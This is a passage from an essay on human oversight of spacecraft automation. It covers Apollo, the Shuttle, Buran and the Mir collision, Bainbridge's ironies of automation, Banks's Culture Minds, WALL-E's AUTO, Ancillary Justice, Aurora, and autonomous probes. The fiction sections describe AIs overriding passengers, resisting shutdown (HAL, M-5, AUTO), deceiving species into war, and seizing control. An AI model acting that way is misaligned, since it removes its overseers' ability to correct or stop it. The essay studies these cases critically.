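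No crew ever landed using P65, Apollo's automatic landing program, so nobody knows how often it would have failed. The nearest comparison is NASA's uncrewed Surveyor landers, which could not choose a landing spot. Five out of seven landed safely between 1966 and 1968, a decent record for robotic landers but one that would be terrible for crewed flights. However, Eppler suspects that engine trouble rather than terrain caused the two losses.

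The commanders wanted to fly. Armstrong had spent 285 of his 959 training hours in lunar module simulators, and he also flew a jet-powered training craft from which he once had to eject. But the need to choose a safe spot does not fully explain why they took manual control, because in P64 a commander could reject a boulder field with a few nudges of the stick and leave the flying to the computer. The alarms deprived Armstrong of much of that opportunity. The others had a reasonable case for using P66, because rocks and slopes big enough to tip the craft over showed up clearly only near the ground. On this evidence, the landings needed a person to pick the place, and the commanders preferred to fly the last 150 m by hand partly for practical reasons and partly because of how they saw their job.

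People also disagree about whether the commanders really flew the landings. Spitzmiller points out that the computer flew the supposedly manual landings, since it turned the pilot's inputs into thrust. Eppler, a pilot himself, replies that modern airliners and fighters work the same way, and that most of flying is judging what the vehicle is doing and what it should do next. Both descriptions of P66 are accurate, since the commander had the authority even though the computer had most of the operational control.

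In February 1971, Apollo 14 tested a different power, the ability to correct the machine. Before the descent, controllers noticed that the computer was getting an abort signal nobody had sent. Tapping the abort button made the signal come and go, so loose debris was probably shorting the switch. During the descent, the computer would check for the signal every quarter of a second and abort the landing if it appeared.

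Don Eyles, who had written the landing code, had less than four hours to find a workaround. He first thought of turning off the flag that allowed automatic aborts, but he saw that ignition would turn it on again. He then found a way to make the computer register an abort as already in progress, so that it would not start another. Controllers read the keystrokes up to the crew. Edgar Mitchell typed one set before ignition and the rest during the burn, while Alan Shepard opened the throttle by hand. With the automatic abort disabled, the crew would have had to start any real abort themselves and fly it on the backup computer.

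The correction worked because Eyles knew the program down to individual memory locations and because the software could not resist the change. Such detailed knowledge would be much rarer for ships with larger programs.

### The Shuttle and Buran

On 15 November 1988 the Soviet shuttle Buran circled the Earth twice with nobody aboard and landed on a runway at Baikonur in a strong crosswind, only a few metres from the centre line. During the approach it made a turn that surprised the controllers. The software had chosen a longer path to the runway to give the craft more time to lose surplus energy. The choice was sound, but at first the people watching could not tell whether the software was responding to the wind or malfunctioning.

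NASA's Space Shuttle also had an automatic landing system, but Ragsdale reports that no crew used it all the way to touchdown in 135 flights. On the first flight, in 1981, the autopilot was meant to handle most of the return, but at about 20 times the speed of sound the craft began to swing from side to side. John Young, who had also commanded Apollo 16, took control to stop it. He flew the later turns by hand too, switching back to the autopilot between them, and then landed the craft himself.

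The Shuttle's third flight, in 1982, came closest to an automatic landing. The system flew the craft down to about 38 m above the runway. The commander then took over, and the handover caused a severe pilot-induced oscillation seconds before touchdown, in which each correction comes slightly late and adds to the next swing. The landing succeeded. Later crews took control much earlier, once the Shuttle had slowed below the speed of sound.

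Buran showed that a spaceplane could land without a pilot. But a runway is a far easier target than the Moon, because its position is known to the metre, radio beacons guide the approach, and there are no boulders. Buran never flew again, so its one success cannot show that software was safer than the Shuttle's pilots, who landed safely every time their craft reached the runway. NASA had a working alternative to its pilots but very little reason to try it with a crew aboard.

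### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The trouble on the Shuttle's third flight resembles a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described at about the same time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants such as power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks that people are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates every task that is understood well enough and leaves the operator the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

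Taking over from automation is harder than controlling the process by hand used to be. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how hard to push and when. A former expert may therefore make a clumsy correction that sets the process swinging, and be unable to tell whether the fault or the correction caused the swing. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too. Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what the process is currently doing, and Bainbridge notes that people running a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who has to take over suddenly has not had that time. Since a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, it also requires more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice.

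Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where very little happened for at most about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. She writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The controllers who watched Buran make its unexpected turn were in a similar position.

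Her remedies are practical, though some reduce efficiency. Operators should spend a short part of each shift controlling the process by hand, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If people have to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even when a faster method exists. Failures that do damage within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

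Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators need practice in solving problems as well as in following procedures. The operators of a very reliable system may need the most expensive training, because they hardly ever intervene.

Apollo mostly avoided these problems. The commanders expected to take over on every flight, had practised doing so for hundreds of hours, and had a minute or more during the approach to get a feel for how the craft moved. Bainbridge also offers a better explanation than pride for their wish to fly. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. She suggests that one benefit of having a skill is knowing that you can take over if you have to. On that view, the astronauts' insistence on flying helped keep the override usable. The drawback is that a crew flying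 manually goes without whatever the automatic system does better.

### The Mir collision

Uncrewed Progress freighters supplied Russia's space station Mir, normally docking automatically using a Ukrainian radar system called Kurs. According to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, Kurs became too expensive after the Soviet Union broke up, and the Russians turned to an existing manual system, TORU. A cosmonaut aboard Mir used hand controllers to steer the freighter by radio while watching video from its camera. Cosmonauts had docked with TORU before, but only by taking over within the last 200 m. Managers now wanted to know whether it would work from several kilometres away.

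*Collision in Space*, an analysis of the human factors in the accident, describes a first test on 4 March 1997 in which Mir's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, got no picture from the freighter. He broke off the docking and steered the freighter clear using sightings through the windows. The crew's guesses at the miss distance ranged from 30 to 200 m. One suspected cause of the missing picture was interference from the Kurs radar, so the controllers turned Kurs off for the second test, which also left the commander without its measurements of distance and speed.

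The second test, on 25 June, used the freighter Progress M-34. Tsibliyev took control at 6 km, when the freighter was closing at an estimated 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5. Controllers had also asked him to save fuel for a later inspection flight, which discouraged braking. He had to judge the distance by comparing the size of Mir on his screen with a grid. The camera pointed down at the station, with moving clouds in the background, and the picture was poor. He also could not see the freighter through a window when he needed to.

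A change in closing speed only slightly changes how fast the image grows on such a screen. *Collision in Space* estimates that he might have noticed a 5% change under ideal conditions, and would have done much worse with this picture. He realised the freighter was coming in too fast when it was about 250 m away, with roughly a minute left. A cautious American rule of thumb limits closing speed to 0.1% of the distance per second, or 0.25 m/s at that range. Trained pilots can handle higher speeds, but the freighter still hit the station at about 3 m/s after continuous braking.

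The Progress cargo ship struck the solar arrays and hull of Spektr, one of Mir's modules, and air began to escape. The crew had about 28 minutes before the pressure would fall far enough to force them off the station. The collision came shortly before a scheduled radio contact, according to NASA's status report for that day (1997), so they had to act without waiting for advice. The flight engineer, Alexander Lazutkin, had seen the impact through a window and knew which module was leaking. The crew disconnected or cut the cables that ran through Spektr's hatch and closed the hatch about 11 minutes after the collision.

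The station was now drifting out of control and short of power. Michael Foale, the American aboard, held his thumb up against the stars to estimate how fast it was spinning, and he and Lazutkin radioed the result to Moscow. According to NASA, controllers then fired Mir's engines and stopped the spin, though imperfectly and only temporarily. Three days after the collision, the tired crew accidentally disconnected the computer that controlled the station's attitude, and it shut down. A spacewalk in August restored power from two of the four solar arrays that the collision had cut off.

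Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the commander. Ryumin (1997), in *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR Flight Readiness Review*, presented the findings of Energia, the company responsible for Mir, while a separate Russian committee was still investigating. Energia mainly blamed Tsibliyev for braking late and failing to cancel the freighter's sideways movement. It said that at 400 m he had chosen to continue an approach that was already too fast. It also admitted that ground controllers had erred by putting too much faith in his good simulator results and in earlier dockings, and by agreeing to leave the flight engineer out of the operation.

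Energia was judging a test it had helped to plan, so its emphasis on the pilot deserves some suspicion. The word "chose" also implies that he knew how fast the freighter was going. If *Collision in Space* is right, he did not find out until it was 250 m away, and the people who removed the radar data bear much of the responsibility. His last manoeuvre still seems to have been wrong. Later simulations showed that many alternatives, including doing nothing, would have avoided the collision. Some other cosmonauts who tried a similar approach in a simulator after the accident also missed the docking port or hit the station, but in many of those trials the freighter was harder to control than the real one had been.

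Several parts of the story match Bainbridge's argument. Automatic docking had made manual docking rare, and Mir had no simulator, so Tsibliyev had last practised with TORU four months earlier, just before launch. He was reputed to be one of its best operators, but in her account experts also lose skill through disuse. She had also warned about people who learn to work with computer displays and then lose them in an emergency. Turning off Kurs had a similar effect, because it removed both the automatic pilot and the pilot's best instrument.

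But the test differed from the takeovers she mostly had in mind, in which an automatic system fails and an operator must step in after hours of dull monitoring. Here the automatic system had not failed, and managers had planned the manual approach in advance to save money. Tsibliyev was also overworked, with only two days of rest in four months of fires, leaks and breakdowns, and part of his pay depended on completing the planned tasks. A rested pilot with recent practice might have avoided the collision, but he would still have had to guess his speed from a blurry picture. The accident is therefore better evidence about missing information than about lost skill.

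The 1997 collision with Mir is poor evidence that software would have done better, because nobody ran the same approach automatically without range data. The simplest precaution would have been to restore an independent measurement of distance, so that Tsibliyev, or a second person beside him, could have seen the excess speed in time to brake. Energia's remedies were to include the flight engineer in future dockings and to revise the crew's training and procedures.

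## Ship minds far above their passengers in fiction, 1987–2015

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks introduced the Culture, a society of humans and machines spread thinly across the galaxy, in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), and kept returning to it until shortly before his death in 2013. Each of its starships has a Mind, an AI so far beyond human intelligence that a crew could not usefully help it. Bowman and Kirk were supposed to be in charge of their ships, but on the Culture's great ships the Mind is in charge and nobody else aboard expects to be. The Minds mostly treat their passengers well, so it is less obvious why those passengers should want an off switch than why Bowman needed one in *2001*, which makes the novels a harder test for the idea of oversight.

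### The ship is the Mind

Banks explained how Minds relate to their ships and passengers in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, which the novelist Ken MacLeod posted online for him in August 1994. A Mind is to its ship as a brain is to a body, and the rest of the ship supports and carries it. Humans have no part in running the ship, and Banks puts their status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The largest ships, General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and house millions of people and machines. Each one holds all the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the Culture can do elsewhere, so it needs no mission control.

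Banks said that strong AI would clearly arrive before true interstellar travel, and that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011). He thought machines would do everything better than people except be human, so people might as well stop competing.

*The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) cites a scene in the novel *Excession* (1996) where a drone, a robot far less capable than a ship's Mind, checks all its systems, scans its surroundings and thinks over its situation in less than two seconds. No passenger could approve a Mind's actions at that speed.

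In the novel, a mysterious object, apparently older than the universe, appears at the edge of Culture space, and an informal group of Minds takes charge of the response. Some of them also trick a sadistic alien species, the Affront, into stealing Culture warships, to create an excuse for a war that would end its cruelty. Another ship, the *Sleeper Service*, agrees to help only if a man named Genar-Hofoen comes aboard to meet Dajeil, the lover he betrayed forty years earlier. The ship had encouraged their affair and feels guilty about how it ended. The human characters are therefore busy with an old romance while the Minds decide about war and peace, and Fetlińska notes that the human population is blissfully unaware of the larger events.

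### The four powers aboard a Culture ship

People in the Culture do have some say over aims. Any citizen, human or machine, can call a vote on any issue, and everyone affected may take part. *Look to Windward* (2000) describes a dispute on an Orbital, one of the huge ring-shaped habitats where most citizens live. A man wants to run cable cars across a wilderness. The Mind in charge declines to build them but lends him the manufacturing capacity to do it himself. Opponents start undoing his work, and the residents settle the matter in a long series of votes, some about who may vote. He gets to finish his line if he promises not to build another, and the Mind accepts the result although it never liked the project.

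Voting counts for less on a ship because, as Banks concedes, a starship's cohesion limits what its passengers can vote on. Even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest enlarging the park or making a detour to watch a supernova, though if a ship is pretending, the guests presumably cannot tell. They also have no say over what the ship wants, since other AIs have designed the Minds for nearly all of the Culture's history. Humans did influence the earliest designs. According to *Look to Windward*, builders pass on some of their own civilisation's character to their AIs, partly because it would be foolish to create a superior mind that might loathe them. AIs built without any such inheritance leave the material universe almost at once. Humans therefore had their most important influence on the Minds' aims thousands of years before any of the present passengers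 were born.

Passengers keep the power to approve or refuse only what the ship does to their own bodies or minds. The *Sleeper Service* stores people in suspended animation and poses them in scenes from famous paintings and battles, but it asks them first. Minds could read human thoughts but, with one notorious exception, do not. These protections are real, but they are closer to a patient's right to refuse an operation than to a flight director's "go", because no passenger approves a course change.

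Nobody can override a Mind. Someone determined to fly can get a ship without an AI, but Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations, may follow that person anywhere and prevent any harm. The machines also handle their own correction. Banks writes that the few AIs that turn out with personality problems can choose a cooperative redesign, a more limited role or a supervised exile. *Excession* remarks that a Mind, like an ancient computer, becomes a lump of matter if somebody pulls out the plug or hits the off button. The passage explains why Minds who spend their time in simulated universes must still look after their hardware, and it describes no off button that a passenger could reach.

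Most of a Mind's work belongs at level 9 or 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer does the job and chooses what to tell people about it.

### Leaving, persuading and relying on other Minds

The Culture has other ways to limit a Mind, and the simplest is to leave. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, discusses "The State of the Art", in which a Culture ship secretly visits Earth in 1977 and one of its people, Linter, decides to stay. The ship, *Arbitrary*, disagrees with him but lets him go because it cannot reasonably conclude that he is mad. The ship behaves decently, but it is still the judge of his sanity, as HAL was of Bowman's. Anyone who leaves the Culture entirely also gives up its technology and is watched by Contact. A passenger who only changes ships will still live aboard one run by a Mind.

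Whole communities can leave on better terms. Before the Culture's great war with the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and much of this Peace faction never came back. Banks argued that a ship in deep space has to be nearly self-sufficient, so a distant government can't besiege it and can do little except destroy it, losing whatever the ship was worth. He concluded that rebellion is easier in space than on a planet and that some degree of anarchy is likely there. The argument is fairly convincing about a ship's independence from Earth, but it doesn't extend to the passengers, because the Mind controls the air they breathe and has no need to besiege them.

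Minds and passengers can persuade each other. Minds like company, collect gossip about their former passengers and care what others think of them. When Dajeil refuses to see Genar-Hofoen, the *Sleeper Service* could easily force a meeting, but it pleads with her instead, protesting through its humanlike avatar that it has brought him all this way for her. A passenger with a good argument may well change a Mind's plans, but the decision stays with the Mind, just as the decision to shut down stayed with M-5 when Kirk talked it into doing so.

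The strongest check on a Mind is other Minds, since only they are fast and clever enough to notice what it is doing. In *Excession*, this check has mixed results. The *Grey Area*, a ship that reads people's thoughts, gets an obscene nickname and becomes an outcast, but one reader in the online discussion *the culture novels as a dystopia* points out that no other Mind stops it. Some Minds also suspect the plot against the Affront and look into it, but the war begins anyway. Mutual restraint might work better against a single rogue than against a group whose aims most of its peers quietly share. Passengers who want other Minds to step in on their behalf can only ask.

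### Is this a good outcome?

Banks said yes, with enthusiasm. In an interview that Roberts (2014) published after his death, he described the Culture as a place where nobody has to work and technology is "absolutely at the command of the humans". He added that he meant unthinking technology, which is separate from the Minds. So a citizen commands the lights and the kitchen, but he said in the same interview that a ship was not there to be commanded in the *Star Trek* manner. He defended the Minds by their results: no hunger, almost no crime, lives of three or four centuries, and no exploitation of people or machines. He also thought that a good society must stop people from feeling useless, and suggested that it could adjust how much supervision its factories needed until everyone who wanted satisfying work had enough of it.

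The best-known objection is that such work would not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his work on the dangers of AI, makes it in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), which compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia. In Narnia, four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he could have done it without them. The Minds likewise do not need the Culture's humans, but "the humans need to be needed".

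Yudkowsky sets aside the complaint that Minds manipulate people, since better rules might fix that. He asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth, freedom and prospects of growth without Minds around, and whether they would prefer that. If they would, the Minds are at best a drawback worth accepting. He also argues that the Culture's charity towards other civilisations cannot give its citizens a purpose, because a Mind could do the same good faster and the purpose would disappear once everyone had been rescued. He proposes either keeping superintelligences out of the sphere in which humans act or giving the humans different emotions. He would let existing people grow more intelligent over time, perhaps until they became Minds themselves.

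Yudkowsky's objection is distinct from a complaint about lack of oversight, and it would remain even if the Culture gave its humans all four powers. Suppose a passenger could veto every course change but knew that the Mind's choice was always better. Using the veto would only make things worse, and the passenger would still have no part that mattered.

In one of several replies beneath the essay, a reader argued that humans need the Minds for protection against other humans who seek power. That is a good reason to want guardians, but it doesn't answer the question about purpose. The same reader noted that a handful of people in the Culture can make the right decision every time, and even the Minds respect them for it. In GamesRadar's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, Banks called these people one of his weaker inventions, and they fade from the later books.

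The economic reply was harder to answer. Two countries can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, so a Mind might still find it worthwhile to leave some tasks to humans. Another reader objected that this holds only when keeping the less productive party takes no extra resources. If the same matter and energy could support either a human or more Mind, the Mind gets more done by using them itself. The objection is especially strong aboard a ship, where cabins, air and food all add mass. People stay on a Culture ship because the Mind likes having them, regardless of what they produce.

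Yudkowsky's own remedy also faced an objection. If people can grow into Minds, some will want to do it immediately, and the first to succeed will overshadow everyone else just as the existing Minds do. A limit on the speed of growth would prevent this, but something would have to enforce the limit.

The critic Alan Jacobs worried more about power. In his essay *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), he observes that the Minds monitor everyone and designed Marain, the Culture's language, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone sees a man's character begin to change when he spends too long speaking another language. The Culture's referendums are therefore a weak check on the Minds, which have helped to form the voters' opinions. Banks did not really dispute the point. He told Roberts that Marain encouraged its speakers to think rationally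 and humanely, and so was not culturally neutral.

Jacobs's other main example is the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system. Minds secretly meddled in its politics to make it more equal and set off a civil war that killed billions. In the New Atlantis essay, Jacobs infers that the Minds' wisdom may be mostly control, because they can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs but do much worse with everyone else. When Roberts raised the same case, Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time. He said the Culture admitted its mistake and added the lesson to the statistics that guide its later interventions. A conscientious institution should behave this way, but the Minds investigated their own error and decided what to change, and the Chelgrians could not have forced them to do either.

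The argument has continued since Banks's death. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025) argues that the Culture's humans are closer to pets than to independent agents, and that the human secret agents in the novels are a sham because Minds could build better ones. One reader who largely agreed still preferred the Culture to the alternatives. He argued that humans would have lost the Idiran War if they had insisted on making the final decisions, and that anyone who had to beat Kasparov at chess to stay alive would let a chess program choose the moves. The comparison works well for running a ship but less well for choosing its destination, because a voyage, unlike chess, has no fixed definition of winning.

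Boucher and McAvan (2026) make the political version of this criticism in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. They think Banks's novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, with democracy sidelined. The citizens' vote on cable cars suggests that this is a little overstated, although the conspirators in *Excession* start a war without asking them.

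### AUTO, *Justice of Toren* and the ship in *Aurora*

Other writers in these years gave their ships less freedom than a Mind has, but the people aboard are not obviously better off.

In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), the cruise ship *Axiom* left a polluted Earth for a five-year trip and has been away for 700 years. Its passengers float on reclining chairs, and the captain does little besides make the morning announcements. When a robot brings back a living plant, proof that Earth can support life again, the ship is supposed to return automatically, but the autopilot, AUTO, tries to get rid of the plant. The captain orders AUTO to explain, and it plays him a secret message recorded in 2110, in which the head of the company that built the ship orders the autopilots to take control and never come home because the clean-up of Earth has failed. When the captain objects that this is no longer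 true, AUTO answers that it must follow its directive.

AUTO obeys perfectly, but the man who gave its order died centuries ago and cannot take it back. Flight Rules written before a mission carry a milder form of the same risk, which grows with the length of the voyage. Unlike a Mind, AUTO does not seem especially clever. It has power mainly because nobody aboard remembers how to do anything, a decline like the one Bainbridge described. The captain wins by getting to his feet and turning a switch on AUTO's wheel from automatic to manual. The designers had left an override that AUTO could not disable, and it still worked after 700 years without use, though the captain was barely fit enough to use it.

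In Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), by contrast, the ships' overseer is alive and active. *Justice of Toren* is a troop carrier whose AI also controls thousands of human bodies taken from conquered peoples. Anaander Mianaai, the ruler of the Radch empire, has codes that can force any ship to obey. Mianaai also lives in many bodies, which have split into factions that are secretly fighting each other, each with valid codes. One Mianaai orders the ship to shoot Lieutenant Awn, an officer it loves. The ship obeys, but the same body that killed Awn then turns its gun on Mianaai. The ship is soon destroyed, and its one surviving body spends nearly twenty years seeking revenge.

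Mianaai has stronger versions of all four oversight powers than any real space agency could hope for, and she uses them to make the ship murder Awn, who would have been safer if it could refuse. An engineer could meet every requirement for human control of a ship AI and still build *Justice of Toren*, because the four powers do not determine who should hold them or what happens when two people with equal authority give contradictory orders.

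The ship in Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (2015) eventually acts without orders. It is carrying about two thousand people to Tau Ceti, twelve light-years away, so an answer from Earth takes at least twenty-four years. For most of the journey it looks after its own systems and talks with Devi, the chief engineer, who has it write an account of the voyage. Then a deadly infection ends the attempt to settle a moon, and some of those aboard kill settlers who are trying to return. The survivors begin to fight over whether to try another moon or go back to Earth. The ship locks doors to separate them and announces that it will enforce the law. It also reveals that their ancestors had deliberately forgotten an earlier outbreak of violence. The two groups finally split the ship, and each follows its own plan.

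Robinson's ship takes over the policing but leaves the destination to the passengers, which is a narrower use of force than HAL's or AUTO's. It acts when the passengers' own way of making decisions has broken down and Earth can't help, but it decides for itself when that has happened. A less scrupulous ship could call any heated argument a breakdown, and nobody aboard could overrule it. A rule agreed before launch could at least define a breakdown and require the ship to hand control back by a fixed date.

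### What stories can establish

These stories are no better evidence about real machines than the earlier ones. In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Yudkowsky complained that people who discuss AI often cite films such as *The Terminator* as though they were historical cases. A writer also has to commit to one version of events, whereas a serious forecast has to assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. He adds that a vivid story distorts people's forecasts even when they know it is invented, because they start from it and adjust too little.

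Banks's own remarks show how strongly the needs of a plot can shape a fictional future. He told Roberts that he invented the Culture because he had a character who was a supremely able warrior and wanted him to work for the good side. The Minds' benevolence began as a way to provide that good side. He also told Conyers that most of the Culture consists of people having a brilliant time, which would be boring to read about, so he wrote about the trouble at its edges. Counting good and bad outcomes across the novels would therefore measure what makes an exciting book. The same applies to HAL and AUTO, since a film about an autopilot that works without incident would be hard to sell.

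Fiction is more useful as a source of situations to think about. Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, uses the Culture novels this way, to explore how AIs that manage a community's affairs might change its politics. Even an unlikely scenario can reveal a gap in a design. *WALL-E* raises the problem of who can cancel an order after the person who gave it has died, and *Ancillary Justice* the problem of rival commanders who both hold valid codes. Engineers could check a real ship's rules for both problems with little effort, whereas they cannot run a 700-year trial voyage.

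A story is much weaker as support for a solution, because the writer can leave out the hard part. Banks openly omits the explanation an engineer would need. He called the Culture a symbol rather than a blueprint, and said he had so far resisted the urge to explain how it came to combine such enormous power with such decency.

The distinction has some practical importance because people who build AI read these books. Boucher and McAvan report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the Culture series the best picture of a future after human-level AI, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the Culture's values as "a winning strategy". They caution that novels do not determine what such companies do. It is reasonable to admire the Culture as a goal, but the novels contain no evidence that anyone can reach it, or that passengers who gave up all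 control of their ship would be giving it to a Mind.

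## Robotic spacecraft that plan their own work, 1999–2026

Since 1999, several programs have planned a spacecraft's work and carried it out with little help from Earth, though no program that has run a spacecraft is nearly as capable as a Culture Mind. Nobody was aboard these craft, so engineers could risk giving the programs a good deal of operational control to test them.

### From timed commands to goals

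Operators traditionally run a robotic craft by sending it a list of timed commands. To take one photograph, the craft might turn on the camera's heater at 10:00, take the picture at 10:45 and switch everything off at 11:00. Engineers check the list against the craft's known limits before they send it, so they know what the craft will try to do. But they can't know exactly how cold it will be or how long each step will take, so they leave generous margins, and the craft spends much of its time waiting for the next scheduled command. If a step fails, the rest of the list may be useless, and the craft may have to wait for somebody on Earth to write a new one.

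Controllers can instead send a spacecraft goals, such as photographing certain asteroids by Thursday, and rules it must follow. Onboard software then works out the commands. People still approve the goals and rules, but they may learn of individual actions only afterwards.

Space agencies want spacecraft that plan their own work, partly because messages take so long to reach distant craft and partly to save money. Stahl notes that NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on mission operations during the 2010s, and that a 15% saving would have paid for another small mission.

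### Remote Agent

Deep Space 1, a small NASA probe launched in October 1998, tested 12 new technologies, including an ion engine and Remote Agent, an AI program that could command the probe. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the program's four parts. A mission manager kept the long-range goals and selected those for the next period. A planner turned them into a schedule with some slack, and an executive broke each activity down into commands. The fourth part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing the commands with the sensor readings and using a model of the hardware to work out the probe's state. It then recommended repairs.

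Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May 1999. Engineers had made the camera's power switch appear stuck on, and the software could not tell this from a real fault. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists the software's possible responses. The executive would first try a quick fix, then request a new plan from the planner that still met the goals. If the problem was too serious, it would wait for help from Earth. This time the quick fix failed, so the planner produced a second plan that left the camera on.

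The engineers had already had one scare, when the planner searched for its first plan along a different path from the one they had seen in rehearsals. They later found that the file of asteroid targets on board differed from the one they had used on the ground, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. Buran's controllers had a similar scare when their shuttle made its unexpected turn.

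The team knew when Remote Agent should have shut off the ion engine, so at about 7 a.m. on Tuesday they realised that it had not done so on time. Two parts of the executive that ran side by side were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. This could happen only if the two parts reached a certain point in the code in the wrong order. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. Livingstone did not help because it diagnosed the probe's hardware, and the fault was in Remote Agent's own code.

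The executive still accepted low-level commands, so they used these to find out more and then stopped the experiment. They found the cause by late afternoon and had a patch soon afterwards. Overnight they designed and tested a new six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The probe's managers approved the run but refused the patch, because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in six hours.

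On Friday Remote Agent handled three more simulated faults. It restarted a failed electronics unit, ignored a sensor that was giving false readings, and switched steering modes to work around a stuck thruster. It also encountered a real problem when supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly halted the engine's startup, then continued with a slightly inaccurate record of the probe's state, which turned out to be harmless. The two runs met all the experiment's objectives.

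The refusal of the patch shows that people should not always fix a machine when they can. Nayak and colleagues report that a review board rejected 18 of the 66 changes proposed before the flight, including 6 of the last 10, because each fix altered a system that had already been through several rounds of testing. Often it was safer to leave a bug in and keep the probe away from the situation that triggered it. Apollo 14's controllers accepted a much more hurried fix, but without it they would probably have lost the landing.

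People on the ground kept three of the four powers of oversight in full. They set Remote Agent's goals, could send their own commands, and could shut it down or correct it. They gave up approval of individual actions, since the planner could write plans that nobody had seen. Either the controllers or the probe's own fault protection could shut down Remote Agent with a single command. A separate program then cut Remote Agent's link to the rest of the probe before stopping it, so it could not interfere with its own shutdown the way M-5 did. Nayak and colleagues say this tight control helped persuade the probe's managers that they could easily take the craft back.

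### Earth Observing-1

Remote Agent ran for only 35 hours, but the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, ran for more than a decade, until NASA retired the satellite in 2017. Its software examined images on board for signs of events such as eruptions, floods and melting ice. When it found one, a planner called CASPER changed the satellite's schedule so it could observe the site again. In May 2004 the software detected heat from the lava lake of Mount Erebus in Antarctica, and the satellite photographed the volcano again without waiting for instructions.

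Here the software added its own goals, which Remote Agent had not done. Scientists still controlled the aims indirectly, by choosing which events counted and how each ranked against the images they had already requested. They no longer approved each new observation, but controllers could send different requests or switch the software off.

Nobody could test every schedule that such a planner might produce. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how the developers tried typical, extreme and random values and varied the conditions the satellite might meet. A satellite in low orbit also passes over ground stations several times a day, so a bad schedule need not last long, an advantage that the operators of a Mars craft lack.

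### How Perseverance drives and picks targets

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021. Nobody can steer it live from Earth, so people choose a destination and mark areas to avoid, and its self-driving software, AutoNav, finds a route. AutoNav maps the ground from pairs of images, compares possible paths, checks that the rover's body would clear the rocks, and repeats this as the rover moves.

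AutoNav can do more than stop Perseverance for safety. On a "guarded" drive in June 2021, the software halted the rover in front of a rock, but on a drive in April 2023 AutoNav took it around the hazards (Mercer, 2026, in *AI for Science*). The longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reported that by 11 October 2026 the rover had covered more than 45 km, breaking the off-world record. However, people had planned parts of that route in detail, and in December 2025 a vision-language model on Earth had planned a little of it.

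Another program, AEGIS, chooses rocks for SuperCam, which fires a laser at a target to find out what it is made of. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, a 2023 overview in Science Robotics, explains that AEGIS looks for targets in wide-angle images, so SuperCam can study something interesting during or just after a long drive. Otherwise the rover would have to send the images to Earth and wait for people to choose. NASA's *SuperCam Gains New Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with AEGIS Upgrade* reports that AEGIS picked its first SuperCam target on 18 May 2022 and that the laser hit it at ten points in a line. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) traces NASA's use of the idea on older rovers, from software that picked out images of dust devils to the targeting of Curiosity's laser.

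People still set the aims for both AutoNav and AEGIS by choosing where the rover goes and what kind of rock is worth a laser shot. Within those limits they no longer approve each action, and signal delay prevents them from overriding a turn of the wheels in time. A bad choice by AEGIS wastes a few measurements on an uninteresting rock, so giving up approval there risked little. AutoNav could wreck the rover, which is one reason it is built to stop when it finds no safe path.

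### The Onboard Planner

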